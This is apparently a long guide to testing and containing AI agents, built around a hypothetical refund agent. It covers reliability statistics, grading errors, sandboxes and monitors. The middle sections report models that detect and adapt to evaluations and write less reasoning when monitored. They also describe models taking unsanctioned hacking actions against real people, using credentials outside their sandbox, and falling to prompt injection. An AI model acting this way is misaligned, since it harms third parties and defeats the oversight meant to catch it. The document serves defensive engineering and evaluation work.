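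To grade answers, the maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range they would expect from those results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so the grader wrongly rejected answers that differed only in rounding. In Anthropic's example, an agent answered 96.12 when the correct answer was listed as 96.124991. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one interpretation. The removed task depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

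Nobody noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored only about 20 percent when the benchmark was new. Most never produced a correct answer that the grader could wrongly reject. As agents improve, grading errors make up a growing share of the remaining failures. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

Regrading only the failed runs was an incomplete fix, because it can only raise a score. Nadgir and colleagues later used language models to search the records of both successful and failed runs, and checked the suspicious cases by hand. They found 15 tasks with errors such as wrong answer keys, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. For example, an agent could sometimes copy the answer from a results file that the paper's authors had left in the folder, without running any code.

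On the corrected set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7 percent with Claude Code (95 percent confidence interval 76.4 to 95.9) and 82.1 percent with CORE-Agent. The gap between the two harnesses was much smaller than before, although the tasks had also changed. Opus 4.5 also scored 82.1 percent with a third harness, OpenCode, but its results with CORE-Agent and OpenCode differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, which shows that two agents with equal scores can fail on quite different tasks.

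The shop can avoid much of this trouble by writing a reference solution for each task, a set of actions it knows to be right, and confirming that the grader accepts it. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run. Anthropic also warns that a task is usually broken if a strong model fails it in every one of many runs. The shop should also read the records of some runs that passed.

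### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers report repeated runs in two ways, with confusingly similar names. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all k runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

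An agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has a pass@3 of 98 percent, but a pass^3 of only 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent. High success rates erode too, only more slowly:

| Success rate per run | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 98% | 42% | almost 0% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 97% | 37% |

pass@k is useful when failed attempts are harmless and something can pick out the good one. A coding agent can write three versions of a function, and the developer can keep whichever passes the unit tests. The refund agent can't pay three different amounts and keep the best, so the shop should care about pass^k.

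In practice, p is unknown and differs between tasks. Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. They then average the estimates over all tasks. If 8 of 10 runs of a task succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 47 percent. Cubing 0.8 would give 51 percent, which is too high on average.

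Averaging last matters because success rates vary between tasks. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models they tested, succeeded in 66.5 percent of runs. If every task had that success rate, the chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 would be about 0.03 percent (0.665^20). Its pass^20 was 47.5 percent, because it succeeded every time on nearly half of the tasks and in only about 36 percent of runs on the others. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 had a success rate only about 9 points lower, at 57.4 percent, but its pass^20 was 17.6 percent.

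The shop could find out which kinds of request Opus 5 handles reliably and send the rest to a person. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over more of the tasks, so it could safely handle fewer of them alone.

### How sure 45 out of 50 makes you

If the refund agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its observed success rate is 90 percent, but its true rate, the one it would show over unlimited runs, could well be 82 or 94. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. The method used to compute a 95 percent interval produces a range that contains the true rate about 95 times in 100.

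The interval in most introductory textbooks works badly near 0 and 100 percent, where good agents tend to be. After 50 successes in 50 runs, it would put the true rate at 100 percent, plus or minus nothing. *AgentAssay* uses the Wilson interval, which gives 92.9 to 100 percent in that case. For an observed rate p over n runs, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, this comes to 0.871 ± 0.085, or 78.6 to 95.7 percent.

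The shop then compares the interval with the lowest success rate it will accept. *AgentAssay* replaces the usual two verdicts with three. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85 percent:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
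| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6–95.7% | inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6–94.5% | inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1–93.4% | pass |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60.4–78.1% | fail |

The intervals printed in *AgentAssay* differ slightly from what its formula gives, but they lead to the same verdicts. If an agent's true success rate is 5 points above the threshold, it may take 200 runs to confirm that it passes, because halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

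The cost of 200 runs depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so this one test would cost $1,000 to $3,000. But its own 7,605 runs of simpler tasks cost $227 in total, about 3 cents each.

If testers respond to an inconclusive result by adding runs until the agent passes, the real error rate will be higher than the interval suggests, because each extra look at the results is another chance for a bad agent to pass by luck. The shop can fix the number of runs in advance or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks. *AgentAssay* uses a sequential test from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the tester chooses an acceptable success rate and an unacceptable one, such as 90 and 80 percent. After each run, the test updates a score for how much better one rate fits the results than the other, and it stops when the score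 crosses an upper or lower limit.

Suppose the shop will tolerate a 5 percent chance of rejecting an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and a 10 percent chance of accepting one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 runs. By Wald's formulas, the sequential test needs about 54 on average at either success rate, although an unlucky series can take longer.

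Testers also have to set the threshold before testing starts, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends keeping separate figures for matters such as task success and rule compliance instead of blending them into one score. A threshold of 85 percent might suit an agent that drafts replies for a person to check. For an agent that pays out refunds by itself, the same threshold would allow 150 mishandled requests a day out of 1,000. Comparing two versions of an agent requires a different calculation, because both measured rates are uncertain.

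### When nothing goes wrong

An agent can pass every run of a test and still be unreliable. If its true failure rate is 2 percent, it has a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of passing 50 runs in a row.

According to the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If the failure rate is q, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. This probability falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/n, and a higher failure rate would make n straight successes even less likely.

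So 300 clean runs show that the refund agent fails at most about 1 percent of the time, which could still mean 10 mishandled requests a day. To show that it mishandles at most one a day, the shop would need 3,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. The number of runs needed grows so fast that, for rare and very damaging errors, it makes more sense to prevent the action than to keep testing.

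The rule is also useful for judging other people's perfect scores. GitHub's method made no mistakes in 25 runs, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. Opus 5 could still be failing about one time in seven on the tasks it passed 20 times out of 20.

### Why 20 runs of 10 tasks aren't 200 tasks

The Wilson interval and the rule of three assume that runs are independent. If the aim is to predict how the agent will do on new requests, repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. An agent that misunderstands orders with 14 items will probably misunderstand one of them in most of its 20 attempts, so the last 19 attempts add little to the first.

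Suppose the shop runs 10 different requests 20 times each. The agent gets eight of them right every time, one right 18 times and one right only twice. That makes 180 successes in 200 runs, the same total that earned a pass against the 85 percent threshold. But 18 of the 20 failures come from one request. If the shop had happened to choose two requests of that kind instead of one, the success rate would have been about 81 percent.

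A fairer calculation treats each request's success rate as one observation. The 10 rates have a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 28 points, so the standard error is 28 divided by the square root of 10, or about 9 points. With so few observations, the 95 percent interval extends a little more than two standard errors each way, from roughly 70 percent to the maximum of 100, which changes the verdict from a pass to inconclusive.

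The same thing happens on a large scale. Li and colleagues made 10,140 runs with Opus 5, with 20 runs of each task. If the runs had been independent, the standard error of its success rate would have been about 0.47 points. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, keeping all the runs of each, and got 1.91 points. Running each task only once would have given about 2.1 points, so the other 19 runs made the estimate of the overall success rate only slightly more precise.

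A formula from survey statistics shows how much repetition is worth:

effective number of runs = (tasks × runs per task) / (1 + (runs per task − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 0 if the task makes no difference to the result and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. The figures for Opus 5 imply a ρ of about 0.82. At that value, 20 runs of each of 10 tasks give about as much information as 12 independent runs.

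Runs can also influence one another through the environment. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes from earlier runs. Starting each run in a clean environment prevents this, but a shortage of memory can still make many runs fail together.

Testing many different tasks also doesn't help if they are unlike the requests customers send. Suppose 95 percent of the shop's requests are simple and the agent gets 99 percent of those right, but only 80 percent of the complicated ones. Its success rate in use will be about 98 percent, but a test split evenly between simple and complicated requests would put it at 89.5 percent. Including many complicated requests is sensible because the agent fails on them more often, but the shop should then report the two groups separately or weight them by how often each occurs.

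Repeated runs are still the only way to measure pass^k, and to tell a request the agent always gets wrong from one it occasionally gets wrong. With a budget of 300 runs, the shop could try 200 different requests once each and use the other 100 runs to repeat a few of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests that extra runs are most useful on tasks whose results vary and on those where a mistake would do the most harm.

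## Deciding what to test and what to make impossible

For a small overpayment, one mistake a day may be acceptable. For an error such as deleting the customer database, one a year is too many, and the shop can rule it out by giving the agent no way to delete anything. Engineers call this approach containment. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Showing that a failure is very rare takes more test runs than most companies can afford.
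2. Testers mostly try ordinary requests, but attackers search for the requests that make an agent fail.
3. A model may behave differently when it notices a test.
4. A hard limit stops an action whatever led the agent to attempt it.
5. The limit is ordinary code, which conventional tests can check.

The conclusion is that a company should make any outcome it can't tolerate impossible, and test for the rest. All five steps are broadly right, but each needs some qualification.

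### 30,000 clean runs

By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At 3 cents a run, the cost of the simple tasks in *AgentAssay*, the shop would pay $900. At $5 to $15 a run, the paper's estimate for complex runs, it would pay $150,000 to $450,000 and would have to pay again after switching to a new model.

The runs should also cover different requests, and the shop takes a month to receive 30,000. A grader that wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of good runs will report about 30 false failures in that many runs. If it also misses half of the real failures, 30,000 runs with no reported failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000.

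A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs isn't very rare for a busy agent. The refund agent would fail about once every 10 days. To show that it would delete the database at most once in 10 years, the shop would need about 11 million runs without a deletion.

Testers need fewer runs if they know which requests can fail. Suppose 1 request in 100 involves a large order, and the agent can fail only on those. Then 300 runs of large orders without a failure show a failure rate of at most 1 percent on them, or 1 in 10,000 overall. But the shop can rarely be sure it has thought of every kind of request that could go wrong.

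Agents that work for hours or days are even harder to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses a model that Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026. Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, but the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

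Severe failures can be hard to find even in existing records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found no further cases of similar severity. The filter found no sign of internet access in most of the 481 million transcripts, so four in 481 million isn't a meaningful failure rate. But a company running a few hundred tests would have had little chance of seeing such behavior.

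### Attackers choose their inputs

A measured success rate applies to requests like the ones in the test. Someone trying to cheat the shop will look for requests the test didn't cover. A common method is prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a fraudster might attach a receipt with a hidden instruction to refund the whole order.

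Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports how often such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, on a benchmark. A single attempt succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the text, the success rate was 5 to 6 percent.

Repetition alone could explain the increase. If every attempt had an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 percent. The real figure is lower, perhaps because 0.1 percent is rounded or because the attack never works on some targets. A tester who tried each attack once would report a success rate about 50 times lower than that of an attacker who made 100 attempts. If 20 fraudsters each made 100 attempts, about one would succeed, and each attempt would require only an email.

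A fraudster who finds a message that works can also reuse it and share it with others. The shop's failure rate could then jump overnight, even though the agent hasn't changed. Simulated attacks are a good way to find weaknesses, but their success rate doesn't predict how many real attacks will succeed next month.

### Models that notice tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. In 96 percent of runs in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The finding is relevant to ordinary businesses because Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, is the same model with more safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

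Other developers' models show similar signs. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that thought. In its own audits, Anthropic therefore looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

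A test's accuracy depends heavily on how much the agent changes its behavior when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the measured rate will be 0.08 percent, which is 25 times too low. If suspicion doesn't change what the agent does, the measured rate will be accurate.

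Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, AISI discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people during a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

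For the refund agent, this problem is probably smaller than the other two. An agent that misreads an order with 14 items will most likely misread it whether or not it detects signs of a test. Detection matters more for choices such as skipping an identity check to finish sooner. The shop can make its tests harder to detect by using copies of real requests with the names changed, but it can't be certain that this worked.

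### Limits that hold whatever the cause

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included a step to send the colleague's login credentials to an outside server. Anthropic reports that Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts.

Claude had little reason to be suspicious, because the instructions came from the person it was working for. Anthropic notes that a human contractor would have done the same. But a sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked connections to unknown servers, would have stopped all 24.

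Training is more useful against misbehavior that nobody asked for. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Some of the improvement may be due to test awareness, since Mythos 5.2 voiced more suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes how Anthropic and AISI disagreed after the hacking incident over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognized the evaluation.

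Even if training caused the entire improvement, 3.1 percent is still about 1 scenario in 32. A company that can't tolerate an agent using the wrong credentials therefore has to make those credentials inaccessible to the agent. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

However, a limit covers only the routes its designers thought of. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its designers have identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones. In one case Anthropic describes, the sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the product needed them, and an attacker used this access to get files out.

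### Testing the limit instead of the agent

Suppose the shop limits each refund to $100 and the day's total to $2,000. The payment software runs this check before paying:

```python
def refund_allowed(amount, paid_today):
    return 0 < amount <= 100 and paid_today + amount <= 2000
```

Unlike the agent, this function meets every assumption behind a unit test. The shop can test refunds of $0, $100 and $101, and daily totals just below and just above $2,000. These tests remain valid if the shop replaces the model.

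Ordinary code can still have bugs. If the shop has already paid out $1,900 today and two $100 refunds arrive at the same moment, both checks may read $1,900 and approve the refunds, bringing the total to $2,100. Programmers prevent this by making the database handle one refund at a time, but they have to remember to do it.

The limit also depends on two conditions that Schneider sets for any such mechanism. Every payment has to go through the check, and the agent must not be able to tamper with it. If the agent can edit the file that stores `paid_today`, it can reset the total to zero.

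### How much the refund agent could lose

Suppose the agent has passed 50 test runs with no failures. Its failure rate could still be about 6 percent, or 60 of the day's 1,000 requests. If each failure is a wrong refund of $100, the shop loses $6,000 a day. The daily cap limits the loss at any failure rate:

| Failure rate | Wrong refunds attempted per day | Largest daily loss, $100 cap per refund | Largest daily loss, $2,000 daily cap added |
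| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2% | 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 6% | 60 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 |

After 150 test runs without a failure, the shop could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 2 percent, which would also imply a loss of at most $2,000 a day. The test is easy to run, but its result applies only to requests like the ones tested, while the cap still holds if a fraudster finds a prompt that works every time.

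The cap blocks valid refunds as well as wrong ones. It works well if most of the 1,000 requests are questions about deliveries and only about 30 a day lead to a valid refund, averaging $40. Those refunds total $1,200, well below the cap. If all 1,000 requests led to a valid $40 refund, the cap would have to be above $40,000 and would offer little protection.

Wrong refunds could also use up the $2,000 by mid-morning, leaving honest customers to wait for staff. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the shop could lose $60,000. So the software should also alert someone when the day's refunds are unusually high.

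### Sorting the agent's actions

The shop can decide how to treat an action by asking how much harm a single mistake would do and whether code can recognize the mistake without understanding the customer's message.

| Action | What code can recognize | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting orders or changing prices | Any attempt, because neither is part of the job | Forbid |
| Paying a card that wasn't used for the order | Any attempt | Forbid |
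| Issuing a refund | An amount that is too high, or a second payment | Both |
| Reading customer records | A record that belongs to someone else | Both |
| Emailing a customer | A wrong address, but not a wrong explanation | Both |
| Deciding which item is faulty | Very little | Test |

An action is easiest to forbid when the agent never needs it. The shop doesn't have to write a rule about deleting orders if it never gives the agent a tool that can delete them. The rule about cards creates extra work, because a person will have to handle refunds for customers who have closed the account they paid from.

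Refunds need both caps and testing. In the cracked lamp example, neither cap would stop the wrong refund of $55, so the shop can find out how often the agent makes that mistake only by testing it.

### What a monitor can't enforce

Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce in principle. His monitor checks each step of a program and stops the program before a step that would break a rule. Its decision can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

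Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Let G be the set of runs that obey a rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ G ⇒ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ G

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. In other words, every violation happens by some definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it.

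"Never pay out more than $2,000 in a day" is a safety property because once the total passes $2,000, no later action can undo the violation. "Every valid refund eventually reaches the customer" is not a safety property. However long the agent has delayed, it could still pay at the next step, so the monitor can never declare the rule broken. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a monitor forbids a seller who has been paid to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller can obey by keeping the money and doing nothing.

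Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Pay valid refunds within 48 hours" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite time. But the monitor can only stop the agent, and the deadline can still pass with the refund unpaid. The shop can write software that alerts a person after 40 hours, but that person then has to handle the refund.

Information leaks are difficult for another reason. Whether an email reveals something about another customer can depend on how the email would have differed if that customer's data had been different, and a monitor sees only one run. The shop can instead enforce a stricter rule that lets the agent read only the records of the customer it is serving. This also rules out harmless actions, such as checking whether other buyers of the lamp reported the same crack. An agent forbidden to do anything would commit no violations and do no work,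 so a record with no violations is not evidence that an agent does its job.

In principle, a monitor could prevent the $55 refund that the caps miss, because paying the wrong amount is a bad thing that happens at a definite step. Schneider's proof therefore doesn't explain why the caps miss it. But the monitor would need code that works out the right amount from the customer's email, and a shop with such code wouldn't need an agent to choose the amount. Testers also need the right answers, but they can work them out by hand for a few hundred requests, whereas a monitor would need the answer to every live request before the money goes out.

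### The case for putting training and testing first

People who prioritize model training and testing can accept all of this and still argue that containment solves the easier part of the problem. Containment works best on actions that aren't part of the agent's job, and companies keep expanding that job. A year before it described its containment methods, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. It now grants that access routinely. When an agent needs dangerous access to be useful, the company depends on the agent to use that access well.

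Training can also improve behavior in situations that nobody foresaw, which a list of forbidden actions can't do. Anthropic acknowledges that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions. Sandboxes can also fail, as they did in the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. With the sandbox broken, only better judgment by the model could have prevented the harm.

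Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first argues, from experience with earlier models, the training process and test results, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) It then argues that if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If that is right, containment is least reliable against a severely misaligned model, which is when a company most needs it.

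This is a strong argument about agents with very broad access, but the evidence from training and testing is also shaky. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and cites recent incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason. The *Risk Report* lists as one of its limitations that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

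The shop's decision is much easier. It can't retrain the model, but it can choose one that follows rules well, and a programmer can add the caps in an afternoon. It should then spend most of its testing budget on refunds under $100, where an agent can pay the wrong amount without breaking any rule.

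## Building the sandbox and checking that it holds

If the agent can only look up orders, issue refunds and email customers, the shop can easily enforce the $100 cap on every payment. But suppose the shop also lets the agent write and run short Python scripts to read the spreadsheets and scanned receipts that customers attach. A script can open any file and contact any server that its user account can reach. It could read the payment service's key from a settings file and pay a customer directly, bypassing the cap.

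A sandbox closes such routes. To build one, the shop lists what the scripts need and denies everything else.

### What the scripts need

| Resource | What the scripts need | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | The customer's attachments and a place to save results | Read one folder, write to another, see nothing else |
| Network | Nothing | No connections |
| Credentials | Nothing | No passwords or keys inside the sandbox |
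| Processes | Python and perhaps a helper program | 20 processes and 1 GB of memory |
| Running time | A few seconds | Stop after 60 seconds |

The limits on processes and running time mostly guard against accidents, such as a script that starts copies of itself until the server stops responding. A coding agent needs looser limits. The container in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) allows 200 processes, caps memory and processing power, and makes system files read-only.

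The shop probably won't get the list right the first time. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, advises developers to start with minimal permissions and read the logs of blocked attempts. A blocked attempt may involve something the task needs that the shop forgot to list, or it may be something the sandbox is there to stop, so the shop shouldn't add everything in the log to the list.

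The shop also has to decide how long each sandbox lasts. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* distinguishes between sandboxes that reset their files after a session of minutes or hours and ones that keep them for days or weeks. The refund agent should get a new sandbox for every request, so that one customer's receipts can't turn up in another customer's case and an instruction hidden in an attachment disappears with the sandbox. Agents that work on one project for weeks don't have this protection. Anthropic warns that if an injected instruction gets into files that persist between sessions, the agent reloads it every time it starts.

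### Why file and network limits need each other

Limiting either a script's network access or the data it can read might seem enough to contain it. Without network access, a script can't send out the payment key even if it can read it. Letting a script see only one customer's attachments leaves it little to steal, even if it can connect anywhere.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, explains why both file and network limits are necessary. Without a network limit, an agent can leak any file it is allowed to read, and the refund agent has to read a receipt with a customer's name and address on it. Without a file limit, an agent can escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by altering a program that other software later runs outside the sandbox. It could also delete the shop's price list, which requires no network access.

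Keys and passwords are safest outside the sandbox, in software that uses them on the agent's behalf. Anthropic does this in the web version of Claude Code, where the agent often has to send code to GitHub, a site that stores software projects. The real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a substitute that works only with Anthropic's proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to the agreed branch of the project, then attaches the real credential. The shop can likewise keep its payment key in the payment software, next to the code that checks the cap.

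According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, begins with a setup phase that can use the network and any secrets, such as credentials, to install what the project needs. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

### Following a blocked command

Suppose one of the shop's developers asks Claude Code to run a script that converts prices into euros. The script downloads exchange rates from an unapproved site.

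1. The model returns a tool call to run the script in the shell, the program that carries out typed commands.
2. The harness starts the script inside the sandbox. If the developer has chosen to approve sandboxed commands automatically, no prompt appears.
3. The operating system applies the file and network limits to the script and to every program the script starts. The script has no direct route to the internet, only a local connection to a proxy outside the sandbox.
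4. The script requests the exchange-rate site. The proxy looks up the site's name in a list of approved domains and doesn't find it.
5. The developer sees a prompt and can refuse, allow the connection once or add the site to the list. A company can turn these prompts off, in which case the proxy refuses every site that isn't on the list.
6. If the developer refuses, the connection fails and the harness returns the error to the model.

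The model might then use saved exchange rates or explain the problem to the developer. It can also request the developer's permission to run the command outside the sandbox, but a company can disable this option.

The script can't rewrite the list of approved domains, because the proxy is outside the sandbox. But the proxy checks only the site's name and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't examine what the script sends. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out, and that relying on the site name a program supplies isn't a complete defense.

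By default, sandboxed commands can write only inside the current project, but they can read almost the whole computer, which can include files where developers keep passwords. To prevent this, a developer can use one setting to block reading the home folder and another to allow reading the project folder again. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Permission rules govern the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, and when the agent controls the screen, it works on the real desktop.

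In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, but fewer prompts may improve safety indirectly, because people who see prompts all day stop reading them.

### The Codex sandbox

Codex on a developer's own machine works much the same way. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs Codex starts, such as git and package installers, inherit its limits. By default, Codex can edit files in the project but has no network access, and it needs approval to exceed these limits.

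Codex's network settings are easy to get wrong. Turning on network access lets commands reach any site unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy that enforces a list of domains. Turning on only the proxy has no effect, because the network stays off.

Codex also protects a few folders inside the project it is editing. The folders that hold its own settings and git's history of the project are read-only. Otherwise, the agent could change settings that take effect the next time it starts.

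OpenAI (2026) describes a stricter setup for its own employees, who can't switch the sandbox off. The company's network policy allows the sites it expects Codex to need, blocks some others and requires approval for the rest. Login credentials stay in the operating system's password store.

### Four kinds of wall

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start processes and send data. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how directly the agent's code can reach the computer's real kernel.

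| Type | How it separates the agent | Overhead | What it usually protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | The real kernel enforces limits on files and connections | Very low | The rest of the user's computer |
| Standard container (Docker) | The agent has its own view of files and processes but shares the real kernel | Preparing and starting the container | Other programs on a server |
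| Container with gVisor | A substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, handles the agent's requests | Slower file access | A provider's servers and its other customers |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker, or the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows) | The agent has a separate kernel on simulated hardware | Starting another operating system | Everything on the host except the folders it shares |

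*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) argues that a standard container is too weak for code written by an agent, because a single bug in the kernel it shares with the host can let the code escape. It recommends gVisor or Kata Containers instead. Kata runs each workload in a small virtual machine. Operating-system sandboxes also share the host's kernel, so the same objection applies to them.

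The stronger types of sandbox often slow agents down only slightly. In a healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files from start to finish took about 20 to 40 percent longer, but this hardly affected the agents' response times.

Overhead matters more for very short commands. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that preparing a container or a small virtual machine can be disproportionate for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Its own operating-system sandbox is meant to start in less than 10 milliseconds. The refund agent could avoid most of the overhead by starting one virtual machine per request and running all of that request's scripts in it.

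The ranking by strength is based mainly on how the systems work, because there is little data on how often agents escape from them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* found that when a container has weaknesses, models can identify and exploit them. But *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) notes that this benchmark covers only Docker-style containers, and that no equivalent exists for gVisor or Firecracker. Agents can escape from virtual machines too, and one did so quickly in a test described in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026).

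For the refund agent, gVisor or a small virtual machine seems sensible because its scripts open files that strangers supply. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) suggests that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's machine, but that tests of hacking ability need a whole system of controls and monitoring around the sandbox.

Some agents come without a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven systems. As of July 2026, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had built-in sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. Aider and OpenClaw had none, and Pi had one only if the user added an extension. OpenCode relied on permission rules alone, even though it is a large project with about 578,000 lines of code.

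### One company, three sandboxes

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation in each of three products. It chose each type based on what it had to protect and whether the user could judge what the agent was doing.

Claude runs code in the chat service claude.ai on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the main aim is to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. This setup makes the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's own files.

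Claude Code needs those files. It runs on the user's machine in the operating-system sandbox, and the user decides whether to allow exceptions. Most of its users are developers, who can usually tell whether a command is dangerous.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and its users often can't read shell commands. Asking them to approve a command that finds and deletes files would do little to protect them. Anthropic therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access only the workspace folder the user has chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a temporary token with limited permissions. Claude can still damage files in the workspace, so users can make a folder read-only, or let Claude edit files but not delete them.

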